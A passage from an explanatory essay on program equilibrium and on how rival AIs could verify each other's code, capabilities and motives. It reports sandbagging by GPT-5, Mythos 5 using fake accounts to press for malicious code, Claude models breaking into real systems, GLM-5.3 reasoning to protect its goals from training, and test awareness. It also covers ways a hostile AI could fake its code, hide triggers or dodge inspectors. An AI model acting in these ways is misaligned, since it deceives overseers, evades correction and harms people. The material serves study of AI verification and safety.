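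Two copies of CUPOD with a very small *k* would cooperate, because the proof of defection would be too long for them to find. With a large enough *k*, they would find it and defect. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could also stop cooperating once they do. Two AIs that held back only because neither could prove the other would attack might likewise go to war after opening their code to each other. They would be safer if they adopted a policy like DUPOC's before sharing their code.

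CUPOD also does badly against DUPOC. Critch and colleagues suspected this but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof DUPOC looks for into an equally long proof CUPOD looks for. When the two meet, their searches must therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. So both searches fail, DUPOC defects, and CUPOD cooperates and gets nothing.

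Even specialists can misjudge these designs. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and they expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large *k*, the first program defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program defects also proves the sentence that triggers defection. Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Developers could make the same kind of mistake with an AI policy they meant to be purely defensive.

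### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if A runs B to see what B does, and B runs A, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent to see how the opponent would act against it, and copies that action.

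Suppose ε, the chance that a program cooperates outright, is 5%. When two copies, A and B, meet, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program up the chain then copies that cooperation. The chain always ends, after 20 program runs on average, and both players cooperate every time.

A program that always defects gets 5 points when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2. It would have got 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, no opponent can gain by defecting, even occasionally, as long as ε is at most one third. The same limit applies to how often tit for tat can safely forgive a defection. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat because both begin by cooperating and then copy the other side.

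Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this method works even on programs too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. It requires that a program cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter, since otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter. Oesterheld's program receives the same input in both, but an AI that could check the date or the state of its own hardware might notice the difference.

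If three programs each simulate the other two and ε is still 5%, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the total can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Without a shared list, programs that simulate one another cannot support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's general result.

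### A policy instead of a motive

FairBot establishes only how the other program will act towards it, and none of these programs checks motives. Suppose one AI wants to cover the planet with computers and another wants to preserve it as it is. Each could prove that the other will keep the peace as long as it does so itself, and both would be better off than in a war, although neither would have become friendlier. But a friendly AI would fail the test if its code were too tangled for a rival to prove anything about it.

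Proof of a policy can also be more useful than proof of a motive for preventing a war. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched nuclear strikes when it was about to lose. Gemini could not have predicted those strikes from knowing GPT-5.2's aims, but it could have from seeing a policy that covered losing positions.

An AI that is visibly and unconditionally friendly risks being exploited. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5 points while the other program gets none. The table compares the designs.

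| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | Both cooperate | Exploits it | Both defect |
| FairBot or DUPOC | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| CUPOD | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Exploits it | Both defect |
| Oesterheld's | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect, except when it cooperates by chance |

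The entries for the programs that search for proofs assume a generous limit on proof length. PrudentBot is certain to cooperate with its own copy only if there is no limit. Duclaux and colleagues found that, with a limit, whether it cooperates depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's behaviour with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is arguably in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends. They add that anyone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. For the same reason, a friendly AI would not exploit a defenceless neighbour, but an indifferent one might.

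A friendly AI could protect itself by adopting FairBot's policy, which harms nobody who cooperates. This would show a rival that it will not attack first but will defend itself. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, eight kinds of program met at random, and the higher-scoring kinds became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. Programs that always cooperated survived in most populations, but cooperation was stable only if DUPOC made up at least a ninth of the population.

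The theory assumes that nobody can replace a program after submitting it. If retraining might alter an AI, its policy would have to restrict its own replacement, or the two AIs would have to keep inspecting each other. Otherwise the reason for a preventive war would remain.

### When the code may be fake

Barasz and colleagues call "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial part of their setup. Turchin objected in 2017 that a hostile AI could display FairBot's code and run something else.

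Suppose A sees FairBot's code and believes there is a probability *r* that it is genuine. If A runs FairBot too, it gets 3 when the code is genuine and 0 when it is fake, or 3*r* on average. If A openly defects, it gets 1 either way. A should run FairBot if *r* is above one third. If betrayal would nearly destroy A, giving it −17 instead of 0, *r* would have to be above 90%.

However, a player that can fake its code has an incentive to do so, because it then gets 5 instead of 3. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect.

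Partial evidence may be enough for cooperation if it is hard to fake. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that received only a clue about which of the eight kinds of program they faced. A program cooperated if it assigned at least a certain probability to facing a kind it would normally cooperate with.

| Probability a program required | Share of uncertainty the clue had to remove |
|---|---|
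| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

These figures are for clues based on how the programs behaved. Every simulated population reached full cooperation above the threshold, and none did below it. The numbers depend on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The experiment suggests that AIs could cooperate with only imperfect inspection unless they insisted on certainty.

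Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his online writing on decision theory, and others have discussed how two AIs could avoid relying on the code they show each other. They could do this through the kind of merger that Turchin's opponent proposed, in which the AIs jointly build a new machine and transfer their resources to it. Neither then needs to know what code the other was running, because the old AIs have nothing left to fight with.

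The plan could still work if one AI secretly kept some of its resources. If each started with 50 units and one kept back 10, the new machine would have 90 and would be nine times as strong as the AI that cheated. That should be enough to deter an attack, unless a small hidden force could disable the machine in a surprise strike. A chip supplied by one side might also contain a hidden flaw. And if the two AIs loaded the machine with a large neural network, they could be sure which network was running but not what it would do.

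### Disclosing only what a deal needs

An AI that reveals all of its code could expose secrets that it needs for its defence. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) was the first paper to study program equilibrium between players with private information. In its model, both what a program reveals and what it does can depend on the other side's program.

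In the earlier bargaining example, B could not tell whether A was strong or weak, so it made a low offer, which led to war half the time and left B with 40 on average. If A could prove how strong it was, B could give 75 to a strong A and 35 to a weak one. There would be no war, B would average 45, and A would be 5 better off whether it was strong or weak.

Conditional disclosure could work even if A's strength came from a flaw in B's software that B would want to repair. A's program first reads B's, and reveals the flaw only if B's program is bound to hand over the 75 before repairing it. A need not reveal anything else, such as how much it would suffer in a war. But if a strong A would always prove its strength, B can conclude that an A that stays silent is weak.

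DiGiovanni and Clifton built their programs on Oesterheld's simulation method, so the programs can cooperate with others whose text differs from their own. DiGiovanni and Clifton also found a way to make the programs finish when there are more than two players. Their result still requires that each side can read the other's real program and that what a player discloses is true.

### Language models that read and write programs

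Language models can now play these games themselves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing how well models understand strategic code. Each model was shown 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

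An AI deciding whether to make peace would need to know more than this. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both pass the ten-round test, but only tit for tat would retaliate. The test also did not cover what a program does after reading its opponent's code. A hostile programmer might go further than replacing names, for example by writing a condition that looks harmless but triggers an attack.

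Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two agents running the model Kimi K2 each write a program. The programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code, and each agent revised its program after seeing the other's. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

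The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to feint often, but they did not score much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two kinds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds would spread if higher-scoring agents became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive kind could take over. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their score always took over.

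The programs made little use of their access to each other's code, examining it most in the first set of ten rounds and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond only to the opponent's moves. With ten rounds to play, a program could punish a defection in the next round, so cooperation did not depend on access to the code. A single-round version would be a better test, because a program could then protect itself only by reading the other's code before moving.

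Newer models can also write the proofs that programs like FairBot depend on. In about two months, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. The programs in those proofs are only a few lines long, while a current language model consists of billions of numbers.

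## Checking the motives of present-day models

FairBot searches for a proof of what the other program will do, but nobody can yet prove this about a large language model. A rival would have to rely on weaker evidence about which model is running, what that model can do and what it is trying to achieve. Good evidence on one of these questions can leave the others open.

### Which model is running

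An inspector can identify a set of weights by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If an AI published the hash of its weights, an inspector who later received a copy of the weights could confirm that the copy matched the hash.

The inspector must also confirm that those weights are the ones in use. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in them. The inspector could also take a log of the model's inputs and outputs, rerun a random sample on its own copy and compare the results. If the owner had used a different model for 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time.

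A hostile owner could show inspectors the declared model and do its real work on computers they did not know about. It could steal a chip's secret key or get help from the manufacturer. It could also switch models only when it mattered. If a different model gave just one of a million answers, the one that launched an attack, a sample of 300 answers would have a 0.03% chance of including it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how arms inspectors solved a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. The measurement could not reveal what the Soviet Union intended to do with a missile. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable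 measurement that could detect harmful behaviour in advance.

### What the model can do

In a capability test, evaluators record which tasks a model completes. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it, because it may have failed on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5, a model from 2025, failing on purpose in some tests so that nobody would remove its capabilities.

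Even without deceiving anyone, models can become too capable for the tests to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, but relied partly on extra information from Anthropic that a suspicious rival might not have believed. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

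An AI can therefore pretend to be weak more easily than it can pretend to be strong. Capability tests could help the strong side in Fearon's bargaining model prove its strength, but they would do little to help a weak AI prove it was harmless.

### What the model is trying to achieve

The usual way to look for hostile aims is to put a model in a situation where it could do harm and watch what it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts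 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have noticed that they were in a test.

Researchers cannot always determine a model's motives by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI found that after long training on difficult tasks, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how a test might reward them that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about test awareness. If the model recognized the tests, its good behaviour in them was weaker evidence than Anthropic had assumed.

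An inspector can also overlook bad behaviour. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed this only while collecting material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic missed some transcripts at first even though it owned all of these records, and a rival would see only the records it received.

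These incidents are also hard to interpret. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is in an exercise has done something dangerous, but not necessarily out of hostility. The company's defences would have detected the attack but not the model's mistaken belief.

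Interpretability research tries to avoid these difficulties by examining the model's internals. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In principle, this could expose a hostile aim that the model never acted on during testing. Fujimoto and Benz think the methods are still too immature to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. Even that evidence would not be enough for a rival, because an owner who knew which patterns the inspectors looked for could train a model to avoid them.

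### An outside review of Anthropic's models

One central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without the company knowing. ("Misaligned" here means having aims that the developers did not intend.) Anthropic gives four reasons, drawing on several kinds of evidence, and rates each separately as making such misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely. A rival would need different information to check each reason.

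| Anthropic's reason | What a rival would need |
|---|---|
| Its experience with earlier models | Records of those models |
| Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Records of that work |
| The way it trained these particular models | Their training data and methods |
| Its tests of the models themselves | Access to the models |

Even a rival that had the weights could therefore check only the last reason for itself. For the others, it would have to rely on Anthropic's records, which a dishonest developer could have altered. The rival would have even less reason to trust Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, which the document also includes.

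Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which a rival with only that version would have missed. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

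The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, so the review does not show what a longer inspection of the models would have found. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Much of the reassurance about present-day models came from their limited capability. Two AIs that could destroy each other would not have that reassurance, and each would have to rely on evidence about the other's motives, the kind of evidence METR found inadequate. Limited capability may not reassure people for much longer either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated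 research.

However, a rival might be satisfied with less proof than METR wanted. Failing to rule out misalignment is different from finding it. If the rival had the 50% threshold of Schelling's householder, an inspection that reduced its suspicion from 60% to 30% could prevent a war, even though a great deal of doubt would remain. The same reduction would do much less to prevent war among AIs whose thresholds were evenly spread from 0 to 100%.

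### Whether a verified motive lasts

If an inspector did establish that an AI was friendly, a matching hash of its weights could later confirm that nobody had retrained it. But instructions, memories and tools can change an AI's behaviour while its weights stay the same. Apollo Research found that the goals in GPT-5's instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was, and in Touchent's experiment even the language of the prompt changed how often Claude launched nuclear weapons. The inspector would therefore have to keep checking the AI's prompts, memories and tools as well as its weights.

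An AI that never retrained would also fall behind rivals that did. If it retrained every month, and each retraining had a 2% chance of changing its motive, the chance of at least one change within a year would be about 22%. It would therefore need a new inspection after each retraining.

An AI might also try to influence its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a study for Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found examples in ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and so make it more likely in future, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the test materials did not mention training. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards.

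GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting. A friendly AI that protected its goals this way would be more likely to stay friendly. But a hostile AI could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, so that training never changed its aims. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to study models throughout training, not only afterward. A rival that inspected only the finished model would miss the evidence from training.

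A model's friendly behaviour can also fail to carry over to new situations even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore pass every test that resembled its training and still behave differently in its first confrontation with another powerful AI.

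Other work at Anthropic is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. An inspector should therefore keep its tests secret, because an owner who knew them could train a model to score well without making it any friendlier.

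Some traits may outlast the model that has them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. If this is right, evidence that an AI is friendly is also some evidence about its successors. Inspectors might eventually be able to forecast how training will change a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. With a reliable forecast, an AI could show its rival how its next round of training was likely to affect it, provided the rival knew what that training would be.

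### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection often fails because it reveals either too little to prove that a state is keeping an agreement or so much that it endangers that state. An inspector who visits every hidden missile base can confirm that none holds a banned missile, but also learns the bases' locations, which could be used to target them. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

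An AI that handed over its weights would face an extreme form of the problem. The rival could run as many tests as it liked, but could also search for inputs that made the AI fail and rehearse attacks on a copy until one worked. It could learn the smallest offer the AI would accept in a negotiation. It could also put the copy to work for itself, which would shift the balance of power.

Suppose A is friendly and is deciding whether to show B its weights. If B is friendly, it has a 30% chance of attacking A out of suspicion, and seeing the weights would remove that risk. If B is hostile, it will attack either way. An attack succeeds 30% of the time without the weights and 90% of the time with them.

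| Chance that B is hostile | Risk of a successful attack if A keeps its weights secret | Risk if A shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 13% | 12% | 12% |
| 20% | 13% | 18% |

On these numbers, A should show its weights only if it thinks the chance that B is hostile is below about 13%. Full inspection would then be available mainly to AIs that already trusted each other.

A neutral inspector could keep the weights secret, but the rival would have to trust the inspector's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem. METR had extensive access to private information and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers could not check METR's conclusions against that evidence.

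A neutral inspector that holds several AIs' secrets is also an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data (METR, 2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An AI planning an attack might find it easier to break into the inspector than into its rival.

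Another approach is to verify restraint instead of motives. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states could agree not to build superintelligence and check each other's compliance. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to be isolated from the rest of the economy, and inspection has worked in the past under these conditions. The first condition is doubtful now that companies sell their most advanced models to the public and use them for AI research. The proposal would also come too late if two superintelligent AIs already existed, although those AIs could make a similar agreement not to build stronger successors.

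### Why AIs might inspect each other better than people can

An inspector with a copy of an AI could observe it in a thousand different simulated missile crises, which no government could have done with Khrushchev. Each run would start from the same state, with no memory of earlier tests, and the inspector could change one detail at a time. For example, the inspector might tell half of the copies that their opponent was defenceless and see whether they attacked more often.

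Repeated testing could expose even an AI that was very good at recognizing tests. Suppose a hostile AI notices 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in half of those it fails to notice. Each test then has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, so 1,000 tests would have a more than 99% chance, provided that its lapses were independent of one another.

An AI hiding its motives could protect itself by behaving well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, but it would then have to hold back in many real situations too, which would make its rival safer. A more dangerous AI would misbehave only after receiving a signal that no inspector could produce, such as a password known only to its owner. No practical number of ordinary tests would reveal this behavior, so the inspector would have to find the hidden instruction in the weights.

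AIs could also examine far more evidence than people can. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's initial automated scan had flagged as possibly involving internet access. A person spending one minute on each, day and night, would have needed more than 17 years.

Shared designs might make inspection even easier. If two AIs had developed from the same original model, each could focus on how the other had changed since, and methods that worked on its own weights would be more likely to work on its rival's. But an inspector might also share its rival's flaws and fail to recognize them. Knowing that a rival has identical weights also does not guarantee peace, since the two copies of Claude in Payne's tournament fought each other.

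Most of these advantages depend on having a copy of the rival, which the rival has good reason not to provide. The two AIs could instead build a sealed facility together, where each ran tests on the other's weights and received only the results. A hostile AI might then choose tests whose results revealed how to attack the other. To prevent this, each AI would want to approve the tests beforehand, which would give a dishonest one the chance to prepare for them.
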